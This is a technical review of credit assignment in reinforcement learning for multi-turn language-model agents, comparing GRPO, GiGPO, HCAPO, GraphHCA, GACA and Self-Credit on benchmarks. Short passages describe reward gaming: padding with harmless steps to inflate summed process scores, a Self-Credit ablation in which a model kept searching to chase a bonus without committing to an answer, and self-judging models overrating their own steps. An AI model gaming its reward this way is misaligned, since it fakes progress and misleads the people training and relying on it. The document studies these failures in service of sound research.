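The update from one attempt is the advantage multiplied by a sum with one term $u_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ for each action. Given everything before it, each term averages zero, so terms from different turns are uncorrelated and their variances add:

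$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t\Big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Var}(u_t)\approx T\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the typical variance of one term. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sum to a random walk, which tends to drift further from its start the longer it goes on. The final reward multiplies the whole sum, including the drift.

Under its own assumptions, *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also finds that this source of variance grows about linearly with the number of turns. It uses this result to argue for evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and so don't add up a term for each action. Longer tasks can still be harder for these methods because rewards become sparser.

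The variance grows linearly with the number of turns, so it is 100 times larger with 100 turns than with one. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action also becomes roughly 100 times worse, which matches linear growth only if "noise" means variance. If it means standard deviation, which is in the same units as the update, the ratio is 10 times worse.

Linear growth in variance is most harmful when the signal doesn't grow with it. Pernot and Retault considered a task with a fixed number of critical turns and added routine ones. The average update stayed about the same size, while the variance grew in proportion to the length. They concluded that how much worse uniform credit performs than an accurate critic depends on the share of turns that are critical. If that share is $\rho$, a perfect critic improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

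Pernot and Retault tested this on an artificial task in which a small transformer had to pick the correct door at critical turns, separated by a varying number of inconsequential choices. When every turn was critical, the perfect critic's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times that of GRPO-style credit. With one critical turn in 51, it was 17.4 times. The effect on learning speed was much smaller. GRPO-style credit needed about twice as many training steps as a critic based on extra samples when one turn in 51 was critical, and about the same number when all were. They ran no language-model agents and had no measurements of $\rho$ for real tasks. An imperfect critic also brings noise back to the routine turns, which reduces its advantage.

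Noise gets much worse over more turns even in the 0.95 task, where every turn is critical and none are routine. Suppose one parameter controls the chance of being right at every turn, and the baseline is the true success rate. The standard deviation of the update from a single attempt is then 0.76 times the average update at 10 turns, 3.2 times at 50 and 13 times at 100. Averaging over $n$ attempts divides this noise by $\sqrt n$, so it falls to the size of the average update after about 10 attempts at 50 turns and about 170 at 100.

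Those figures are close to the number of attempts needed for one success, which is 13 at 50 turns and 169 at 100, so the bottleneck in this example is mostly that successes are rare. Jiang and colleagues write that the variance of the final reward can grow exponentially with the horizon. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward can't exceed 0.25, but here it grows exponentially relative to the average reward.

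### A baseline that goes out of date

GRPO's baseline is the success rate at the start of the task. Tan and colleagues object that the chance of success changes during the task. In the 50-turn task, an agent that gets the first 45 turns right has a 77% chance of finishing. If it succeeds, a baseline that tracked the current chance of success would give the next turn an advantage of +0.23, falling to about +0.05 by the last turn. GRPO's baseline stays at 7.7%, so each turn gets +0.92 before any division by the standard deviation.

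Jiang and colleagues looked for this mismatch in an agent that answers questions by searching. They grouped points in different attempts where the agent had seen identical search results, estimated the chance of success at each, and compared it with the baseline. The gap could grow much larger as they allowed more turns. They calculate that an inaccurate baseline adds variance proportional to the square of its error, and that in extreme cases GRPO's baseline is worse than none. They report that GRPO became unstable on longer interactions, while PPO remained stable but learned more slowly because its critic first had to become accurate.

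*SocialRL* (2026), which trains models to hold conversations, derives conditions under which the variance of both PPO and GRPO grows with the number of turns. The relative gap between them can grow, stay the same or shrink, depending on how far off GRPO's baseline is at a typical turn, so PPO's lead doesn't necessarily keep growing with length.

High variance can also make training collapse. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that scores often rose for hundreds of steps, then collapsed just as the size of the gradient surged. They attribute the surge to high variance. To reduce it, they used a baseline that changes from token to token and gives more weight to attempts with large accumulated gradients. Training then stayed stable, and groups of 4 attempts did as well as groups of 32. The model still got only one outcome reward per attempt, so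 at least part of the difficulty with long attempts comes from how the algorithm uses that reward.

### How much can one pass or fail teach?

Even an ideal algorithm can only use the information that the reward contains. A result that is either pass or fail conveys at most one bit, and less when one of the two is much more likely. If the success rate is $q$, the average is

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

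This gives 0.97 bits per attempt at 10 turns, 0.39 at 50 and 0.05 at 100. Failure on the 100-turn task is expected, so it provides very little information.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) argues that a policy-gradient update to a language model can carry information about the reward only through the advantage, a single number with few possible values. The rest of the update depends on the policy and the text it wrote, not on which results the task rewards. Supervised training gets a signal from every token, so when attempts are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousand times less information per token.

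The argument was meant to explain an experiment with LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, training an add-on of the smallest possible rank, with about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so by this count the rewards conveyed at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million attempts, which would come to 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte.

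The experiment is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it closely. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which gives the add-on room for about 6 million bits, so the add-on would probably have worked just as well if each attempt had conveyed ten bits.

The count is an upper limit, and a policy that never succeeds learns nothing. The limit may also apply only to policy-gradient methods. Thinking Machines notes that an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations could learn far more from each attempt. For a coding agent, those observations include file contents and error messages, which PPO and GRPO leave out of the update.

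*sft v rl* (2025), a personal blog post, argues that the information grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts compared, and that one bit per attempt is a conservative figure in many cases. In any case, eight pass-or-fail results can convey at most eight bits.

Other writers have used similar counts to argue that reinforcement learning is inefficient. *bits per sample* treats the information gained per unit of computation as the number of samples per unit of computation times the bits in each sample. Long attempts yield few samples per unit of computation and few bits per sample. For comparison with pretraining, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage capacity for every token it trained on.

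Reinforcement learning works, often quickly, even though the reward provides few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, points to large gains after as few as ten training steps. It argues that the reward's bits all concern the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. A few relevant bits may be enough if the starting model is already close to a solution, though they would not be enough to learn a language from scratch.

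The post also argues that if bits per token were what mattered, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should beat policy gradients, since imitation gets a signal from every token, but it reports that imitation does worse. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information about the task is that they passed. *sft v rl* likewise argues that a filtered attempt provides the same amount of information however long it is.

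### Do step-by-step scores contain much more information?

A score for each of $T$ turns could convey up to $T$ times as much information as one score at the end, so learning from outcomes may take far more attempts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* that, under certain conditions, learning from total scores is harder than learning from step scores by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

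The idea is to work out the step scores from the totals. Suppose a task has two steps, a choice between A and B and then one between C and D. Attempt AC scores 5 in total, BC scores 7 and AD scores 6. B must then be worth 2 more than A, and D 1 more than C, so BD should score 8 even though nobody has tried it. The general method looks for step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, and then trains on them as if someone had measured them. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated average reward is at most about

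$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. $C(\pi)$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did.

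The theorem assumes that the set of attempts is fixed and collected in advance, that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Its polynomial bound can still require many attempts. With the other terms fixed, the number of attempts $n$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps, to guarantee the same error. Going from 10 steps to 50 therefore multiplies the attempts needed for the guarantee by 125.

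Coverage is the assumption that fits language models least well. Suppose we use data from the agent that is right 95% of the time to evaluate one that is always right. If each right turn earns a point and nothing carries over to the next, the new agent takes each right action only 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 times as often as the old one, however long the task. If a single mistake makes the whole task fail, the state has to include whether a mistake has already happened. The new agent then reaches the end without a mistake 13 times as often as the old one at 50 turns, and 169 times as often at 100.

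For a language model, the state is normally all the text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never return to the same state. Discussing a different training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering every step is then essentially the same as covering every whole attempt. The data needed for that can grow exponentially with length. Learning from step scores requires the same coverage, so the comparison with learning from a final reward still holds, but both may need an impractical amount of data.

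The theorem also defines step scores narrowly, as the parts of the reward earned at each step. When the only reward comes from a test suite at the end, the step rewards are zero until the last step, so recording them adds no information beyond the outcome. The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of feedback on steps, such as a teacher marking turn 3 as a mistake.

RLVR also differs from the theorem's setting because the agent produces its own data as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for that case. The amount of data it needs also grows with $H^3$, again subject to a condition on coverage. But the paper also gives a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards remains easy.

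They also showed that first fitting step rewards and then exploring based on them can fail completely when the agent collects its own data, because a wrong estimate can keep the agent away from the attempts that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the rewards and the value of each action together, through an optimisation they describe as computationally inefficient. PPO and GRPO do not use this joint estimation.

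## How much does scoring individual steps help?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to give each step its own advantage without paying people to grade the steps. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, four of these methods beat GRPO by 13 to 25 percentage points with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Part of that gap comes from differences in training length and in who ran the baseline. There is much less evidence from larger models or more realistic tasks.

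### Starting again from the middle

The most direct way to find out what a step was worth is to go back to the points just before and just after it, let the model finish the task several times from each, and compare the success rates. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this for maths in *VinePPO*. They replaced PPO's critic with averages over fresh continuations:

$$\hat V(h_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R\big(\tau_t^{(k)}\big)$$

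Here $\tau_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th continuation from the point $h_t$, and $R$ is its final reward. VinePPO dropped the critic because the critic was barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps in a solution. According to Zhang, VinePPO beat its own PPO baselines on GSM8K and MATH.

Suppose the coding agent that edits the wrong file passes the tests in 3 of 10 continuations from before the edit and 1 of 10 from after it. The estimated effect of the edit is −0.2, the value that a perfect critic would give. But its standard error is about 0.17, so ten continuations from each point are too few to reliably distinguish this mistake from a harmless edit. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 120 continuations from each point.

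Running ten continuations from every turn of a 64-turn attempt would produce 640 partial attempts, about as much work as 320 full ones. For a maths problem, the model only has to reread the text so far. For an agent, the trainer also has to restore the files, browser session or database to their earlier state, and Zhang notes that resetting such an environment can take seconds to minutes. Most methods for agents therefore try to compute step scores from the attempts they already have.

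### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) used this in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, which introduced GiGPO. It collects all the steps that different attempts took from an identical observation, such as the same web page, and compares what happened afterwards. Each step gets the final reward, discounted by the number of steps left:

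$$g_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R,\qquad A^{S}_t=\frac{g_t-\operatorname{mean}(g)}{\operatorname{std}(g)}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover only the steps that started from that observation. GiGPO then multiplies this step advantage by a fixed coefficient and adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose four attempts reach the same kitchen. One succeeds three steps later, one succeeds ten steps later, and two fail. With $\gamma=0.95$, their values are 0.86, 0.60, 0 and 0, which gives step advantages of +1.31, +0.63, −0.97 and −0.97. GiGPO therefore rewards faster successes more.

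GiGPO needs neither a critic nor extra attempts, but it can only compare a step with others if another attempt reached the same observation. A match can also be misleading. The kitchen may look the same to an agent that has already found the apple and to one that hasn't, but their chances of success differ for reasons unrelated to the next step. HGPO, a later variant, takes recent history into account when it groups steps.

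### How likely was the action, given that the attempt succeeded?

If an action is more common in successful attempts than in attempts generally, it probably helped. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\rho(s,a)=\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

Suppose the coding agent opens file A in 50% of all attempts, but in 80% of the attempts that pass. The ratio of 80% to 50% is 1.6, so opening A multiplies the chance of success by 1.6. The numerator is hard to estimate because an agent's possible actions include every command it could write.

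Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the model itself to score each action. It puts the successful outcome into the prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. The model doesn't generate any text, so this step takes only 8.3% of the training time. HCAPO then divides each action's score by the average score in the same attempt, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the discounted final reward. It standardises these values across the group and adds them to GRPO's advantage.

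The formula divides by the probability of that action without knowledge of the outcome, but HCAPO divides by an average over other actions. An action that is easy to predict can therefore score well whether or not it mattered. The limits on the ratio also keep its effect small. With a discount of 0.95 per step, being eight steps further from the end reduces an action's credit as much as going from the highest allowed ratio to the lowest. And because the final reward of a failed attempt is zero, every step in it gets a value of zero before standardisation, even if some of the steps were sensible.

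Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to avoid asking the model. If an action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then $P(\text{success}\mid s,a)$ is just the chance of success from the next state $s'$. Writing $\Phi(s)$ for the chance of success from $s$, the ratio becomes

$$\rho(s,a)=\frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the step's credit. To estimate $\Phi$, it merges the group's attempts into one graph in which identical states share a node. The goal has value 1 and failure has value 0. Every other node's value is the average value of the nodes that followed it, multiplied by a discount of 0.95 so that detours lower the value.

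Suppose four attempts reach the same room. Three open the right drawer, and two of those succeed. The fourth walks away and fails. Ignoring the discount, the room has a value of 0.5 and the open drawer has a value of 0.67, so opening the drawer gets a credit of log(0.67/0.5) = +0.29. All three attempts that opened it get this credit, including the one that later failed. GiGPO would give that attempt a negative step advantage, because it scores each step by the result of the attempt it belongs to.

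GraphHCA then standardises the credit among the steps leaving the same state, which discards the size of the differences between them. The three attempts that opened the drawer end up with an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth with −1.73. When the steps from a state have only two different values, the advantages depend on how many attempts took each option, not on how much better one option was. They would have been the same if the estimated chances of success had been 50% and 49%. At a routine turn, where the options differ only by chance, the advantages should be close to zero.

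The two assumptions fit household tasks and puzzles better than software. If a software test sometimes fails at random, a step gets credit just because the test happened to pass after it.

### Mixing step and trajectory credit

Credit for the whole attempt is coarse, and credit for a step may rest on a comparison with two or three others. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which sets the mixture separately for each step:

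$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A^{E}_t+\lambda_tA^{S}_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

$A^E_t$ is essentially GRPO's advantage and $A^S_t$ is GiGPO's. The score $c_t$ measures how surprising the model's response was, as the average negative log-probability of its tokens relative to the average for that attempt. A response of average surprise gets a step weight of 0.75. One twice as surprising gets 1, so only the step comparison counts.

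The estimate with the smaller error should generally get more weight. If the two errors are unrelated and the trajectory credit's mean squared error is three times the step credit's, the best step weight is 0.75. The argument for using surprise is that a model is less predictable where it has a real choice, and that coarse credit does the most harm there.

A small test supports the first half of this argument. It compared two turns within the same attempt. Two fresh responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising turn and 10.4% of the time at the other. But different actions can lead to the same result. For example, a coding agent may be quite undecided between running one test and running the whole suite, even if the choice doesn't affect the result.

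### Results on household tasks and web shopping

Researchers have tested all four agent methods on ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent reads text descriptions of a house and has 50 steps to complete a task such as putting a clean plate in a cupboard. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million real product pages, the agent has to buy an item that fits a description, usually within 15 steps. The models are Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, trained on groups of eight attempts. The table gives success rates in percent.

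| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GRPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO, in Tan and colleagues | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
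| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

These results are averages over three seeds, except for GACA's. On ALFWorld, every step-level method beats GRPO by far more than the variation between seeds, which was at most about five points. Extra compute doesn't explain the gains either, since GraphHCA's graph calculations took 0.06% of the running time and GACA's mixing took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second update. I trust the basic finding that comparing steps within a group helps small models on this kind of task.

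The ranking among the methods is much less certain. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers, and HCAPO's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is under one point. On WebShop with the 7B model, they report that HCAPO beats GRPO by 7.7 points, but Zhu and colleagues report a GRPO score 9.3 points higher than the one Tan and colleagues used, which puts GRPO above HCAPO. Scores also depend on software and memory settings. GiGPO's score on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model rose from 86.7% to 93.3% in a later paper that used an updated training framework and a longer history in the prompt.

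GACA is the clearest example of a reported gain with several causes. Its 1.5B model trained for 300 updates on ALFWorld, compared with 150 in the other papers, and its 96.9% score comes from the checkpoint that did best on validation. At update 150, the model scored 92.2%. GACA also trained a version with the step weight set to zero, which leaves little more than GRPO. Under the same schedule and selection rule, that version reached 85.9%. So of the 24 points between GACA and the GRPO score it quotes, about 11 came from step credit and 13 from other differences.

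Most of those 11 points don't need the adaptive weights, since a fixed half-and-half mixture scored 93.1%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt gave 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which steps get the higher weights. But shuffling also scored about four points lower than a fixed weight close to the same average, and the reason isn't obvious. GACA's figures average three evaluations of one trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

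Problems like these are common. Zhang's survey covers 56 credit-assignment methods and audits the full text of 42 of the papers. Of those 42, 40 compare their method with one that gives credit to whole attempts, and 39 test what happens without the new component. But only 19 fully match the model, data and training budget in their comparisons. Another 21 match them partly, and the question doesn't apply to the other two.

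Only 10 of the 42 papers repeated the training to measure how much results vary. Seven repeated only the evaluation, as GACA did, and 21 reported no uncertainty. Among the 15 papers on single-response reasoning, one repeated the training. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field, but they are still a good reason not to read much into a lead of two or three points.

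### Larger models and open-ended search

In an open-ended search, two attempts rarely see exactly the same page of results, so *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts two searches as a match if they return largely the same documents. When the record of an attempt gets too long, the model replaces it with a summary that cites the important turns by number. Self-Credit then checks these citations against the other attempts in the group.

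In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets more than the usual credit. The bonus is larger if at least two successful attempts cite a matching turn and no failed attempt does, and it disappears if failed attempts also cite a matching turn. In a failed attempt, a turn gets a heavier penalty if at least two failed attempts cite a matching turn and no successful attempt does. These weights multiply GRPO's advantage, so turns that the model doesn't cite keep the usual uniform credit.

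Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. They used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and three random seeds.

| Method | Accuracy, 8B | Turns, 8B | Accuracy, 32B | Turns, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 10.8 | 33.3% | 13.2 |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 6.7 | 38.2% | 10.9 |
| Summaries with uniform credit (SUPO) | 32.1% | 13.4 | 36.9% | 40.8 |
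| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 37.9 | 47.0% | 39.4 |

Self-Credit beats GRPO by 13 to 14 points, but its agents also write summaries and take about three times as many turns, so the two aren't compared at equal compute. SUPO at 32 billion parameters is a fairer comparison because it uses summaries and about as many turns, and Self-Credit beats it by 10 points. The test has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points, and Self-Credit's 5.6-point lead over ECHO, the strongest competing method at that model size, amounts to about five questions.

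They also trained Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, and tested it with live web search. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, it scored 39.2% with Self-Credit and 34.3% with GRPO. On xBench-DeepSearch, the scores were 16.7% and 11.3%, respectively. These results and those from the 32B model extend the evidence beyond small models in simulated worlds, though answering questions is still very different from fixing software. Zhang writes that researchers have evaluated current methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, far fewer than software agents usually take.

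GiGPO did not carry over well to research tasks. On GAIA, the model trained with it scored 13.3%, down from 23.4% before training. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8B model trained with GiGPO took fewer turns than the one trained with GRPO and never opened a document that contained the evidence it needed. One possible reason is that the discount favors finishing quickly. That is a good sign in a household task, but a research agent that stops early often hasn't found what it needs.

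A turn may also be too large a unit for assigning credit. Zhong and colleagues motivate their method, ProCAP, with a playlist example in which the agent makes progress and loses information within the same block of code. Self-Credit applies the same weight to every token in a turn, and GiGPO applies the same advantage.

### Learned process rewards

An older approach trains a second network, called a process reward model, to score each step. In maths, one way to get training data is to sample several continuations from each step and label the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. VinePPO makes the same measurement but has to repeat the sampling for every new attempt, whereas a process reward model learns to predict the result.

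How the step scores are combined matters, because a model rewarded for their sum can gain by adding safe steps. For example, steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 total 1.9. Adding two lines of harmless algebra scored 0.9 each raises the total to 3.7, even though the bad step is still there. PURE, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps, which doesn't change when the model adds safe steps.

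It is often unclear what counts as a correct step for an agent. For example, whether a search query was a good idea depends on what the search returns. Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, so AgentPRM learns from how its own predictions change from one step to the next, as PPO's critic does. According to Zhang, its developers report that it needs an eighth as many samples. During training only, SWEET-RL gives the critic information that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer. Other methods ask a language model to judge each turn. This is convenient, but the judge's mistakes carry over into training, and a model that judges its own steps may overrate them.

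### When is it possible to know what a step did?

All of these scores claim to measure how much a step contributed. Zhang sets out two propositions about when that is possible.

Researchers can measure an action's effect by saving the complete state just before a step, running the task from there with the action the agent took, then restoring the state and running it with an alternative. If both runs use the same policy afterwards and the same check at the end, the average difference in reward over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to that alternative. The effect also depends on the policy that takes over. For example, opening the right file adds little to the expected reward if the agent can't yet fix what it finds there.

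The second proposition is that a text log, by itself, may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's example is abstract, but it is easy to put into a story. An agent either restarts a server or leaves it alone. A warning light is on half of the time. The agent restarts the server exactly when the light is on, the log doesn't record the light, and every attempt succeeds. Here are two worlds that would produce this log:

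| Light | What the agent did | World 1: restart / leave alone | World 2: restart / leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restarted, and succeeded | Success / failure | Success / success |
| Off | Left it alone, and succeeded | Success / success | Failure / success |

In World 1, restarting always works and leaving the server alone works half the time, so restarting raises the average success rate by 0.5. In World 2, restarting lowers the rate by 0.5. The logs are identical because the two worlds differ only in cases the agent never tried. Collecting more logs of the same kind wouldn't help tell the worlds apart.

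The example depends on the agent reacting to something that is missing from the log. In ordinary RLVR, the trainer has all the text the model read, and the model samples each token from a distribution that depends only on that text. Hidden facts about the environment can make the reward noisy, but they can't affect the choice of action except through text the trainer also has. This is why GRPO's update is sound on average even for an agent that sees only part of its environment.

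The same problem arises when a method ignores part of what the model read. GiGPO treats two steps as comparable if the latest observation is the same, and GraphHCA merges states in a similar way. Anything the agent remembers from earlier can then bias the comparison, as the warning light did, because it affects both the next action and the chance of success. Matching on the complete history would avoid this, but attempts rarely share one for long, so these methods accept some bias so that they have steps to compare. An LLM's assessment of a step, or HCAPO's score, can also be useful for training, but Zhang argues against calling either one the step's causal effect without checking it against restored states.

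### The case for plain outcome rewards

A score for an individual step, such as turn 12 of a coding task, can be wrong. Testing only the finished code avoids this error, though it may not show whether turn 12 helped. If the step scores are systematically wrong, training on more data reinforces the error, whereas more data averages out the noise from giving every step the same credit.

Self-Credit's ablations show that badly chosen step credit can be worse than uniform credit. When Yin and colleagues boosted every cited turn in successful attempts without checking it against the rest of the group, the 8B model scored 28.9%, compared with 32.1% for summaries with uniform credit. With the other checks in place but no extra penalty for repeated failures, it scored 26.5%. That model learned to keep searching and failed to commit to an answer, probably because it was optimising for the bonus on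 cited turns.

Some forms of step credit are harder to exploit. GraphHCA's raw credits sum to the log-value of the last state minus that of the first, so an agent gains no net credit by looping back to a state it has already visited. The method then standardises the credits separately at each state, which removes this guarantee.

Finer credit assignment also depends on having some successes. If all eight attempts in a group fail, GiGPO's step values are all zero, GraphHCA's graph never reaches the goal, and HCAPO has no reward to redistribute. These methods reduce noise in groups that contain a success, but in the 100-turn task, 95% of groups contain none. Rewards for partial progress can help there, and in some experiments they led models to solutions they had not found with outcome rewards alone.

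A fixed compute budget can go toward more attempts instead of better credit assignment. Extra attempts also reduce noise, make a success in the group more likely, and need no matching rule or judge. This tradeoff matters most for methods like VinePPO, which generate many continuations for each attempt. Zhang found no paper that systematically works out how to divide a budget between the two, but guesses that more attempts are the better use of compute for short maths problems, and better credit for long agent tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute.

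## What does it mean to say that training only sharpens a model?

Better credit assignment can make training more efficient, but it leaves open what the training adds. Many researchers think that RLVR only *sharpens* a model, which means moving probability towards outputs the starting model already produces. *On the Limits of RLVR* describes the method as "a conservative reweighting mechanism rather than a catalyst for new reasoning modes". That could mean any of three things:

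- No output with zero probability before training has a positive probability afterwards.
- No solution that was too rare to find in practice becomes common enough to find.
- No new strategy appears, and only the frequencies of the old ones change.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### Zero probability, practical reach and new strategies

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, present a theorem for the claim about zero probability. Training reinforces only outputs that the model samples, so it can never reinforce an output with probability zero. But a language model computes its token probabilities with a *softmax*, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, has a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their theorem therefore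 applies to almost nothing. Even a program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 has a nonzero probability of writing a particular 500-token proof, about one in $10^{2588}$.

A solution's probability can be exactly zero because of how people sample from the model. Wu and colleagues tested models with a "top-p" setting of 0.95, as did Yue and colleagues. This setting keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 95%, and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token can't appear in such a test, however many attempts the model gets. It could still appear in training if training samples from the full distribution.

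Most experiments test the claim about practical reach, which can be false even if no new strategy appears. In the 50-turn task where one mistake ruins the attempt, an agent that takes the right action half of the time succeeds about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises that rate to 99% per turn, the agent succeeds in 61% of attempts. The task is now within practical reach, although the agent already took each of the right actions half of the time. Training can also teach a new strategy without extending practical reach. For example, a model that already solves a counting problem 1% of the time by listing all the cases might learn an algebraic method it had never used.

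The claim about strategies is the hardest to test because it depends on what counts as a strategy. Wu and colleagues found a few problems that only the trained model solved. They attribute these solutions to new combinations of skills the starting model already had, or to old abilities now expressed in a format the verifier accepts. But most new proofs and programs also combine familiar steps, so if new combinations don't count as new strategies, hardly anything a model could learn would count.

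### What would ideal training do?

Suppose training could find the best possible distribution over complete outputs for one task, with no limit on samples or on what the model can represent. The goal is the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of output $y$. The new probabilities have to add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

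$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all outputs into one constant $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}$$

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

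With a 0-or-1 reward, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. A success rate of 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) would then rise to about 96% (odds of about 22 to 1).

| Starting success rate | Optimum, β = 0.3 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.003% | 2.2% | 99.999% |
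| One in a billion | 0.000003% | 0.002% | 98.6% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At Shao and colleagues' setting of $\beta=0.04$, the optimal policy would usually produce a solution that the starting model produces once in a billion attempts. Wu and colleagues use the same formula to argue that RLVR is inherently bound to the starting model, but the formula only rules out solutions to which the starting model assigns a probability of exactly zero.

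The formula assumes that the correct outputs are already known, but real training has to find them by sampling. If the model attempts a task 64 times in each of 100 passes through the data, a solution with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has a 0.6% chance of appearing at all.

The optimum also keeps every correct solution. $Z$ is an average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the starting model's outputs, so it can't be larger than $e^{1/\beta}$. The formula multiplies the probability of each correct output by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, which is therefore at least 1. This factor is the same for all correct outputs, so their relative probabilities don't change.

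*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five outputs. Three are correct, with starting probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two are wrong, with 25% each. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches 20%, 44% and 36% for the correct outputs and zero for the others. Dymetman calls this the *filtered model*, because sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong outputs would give the same distribution. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the optimal success rate but not these proportions. Keeping the proportions minimizes the KL penalty for any given success rate.

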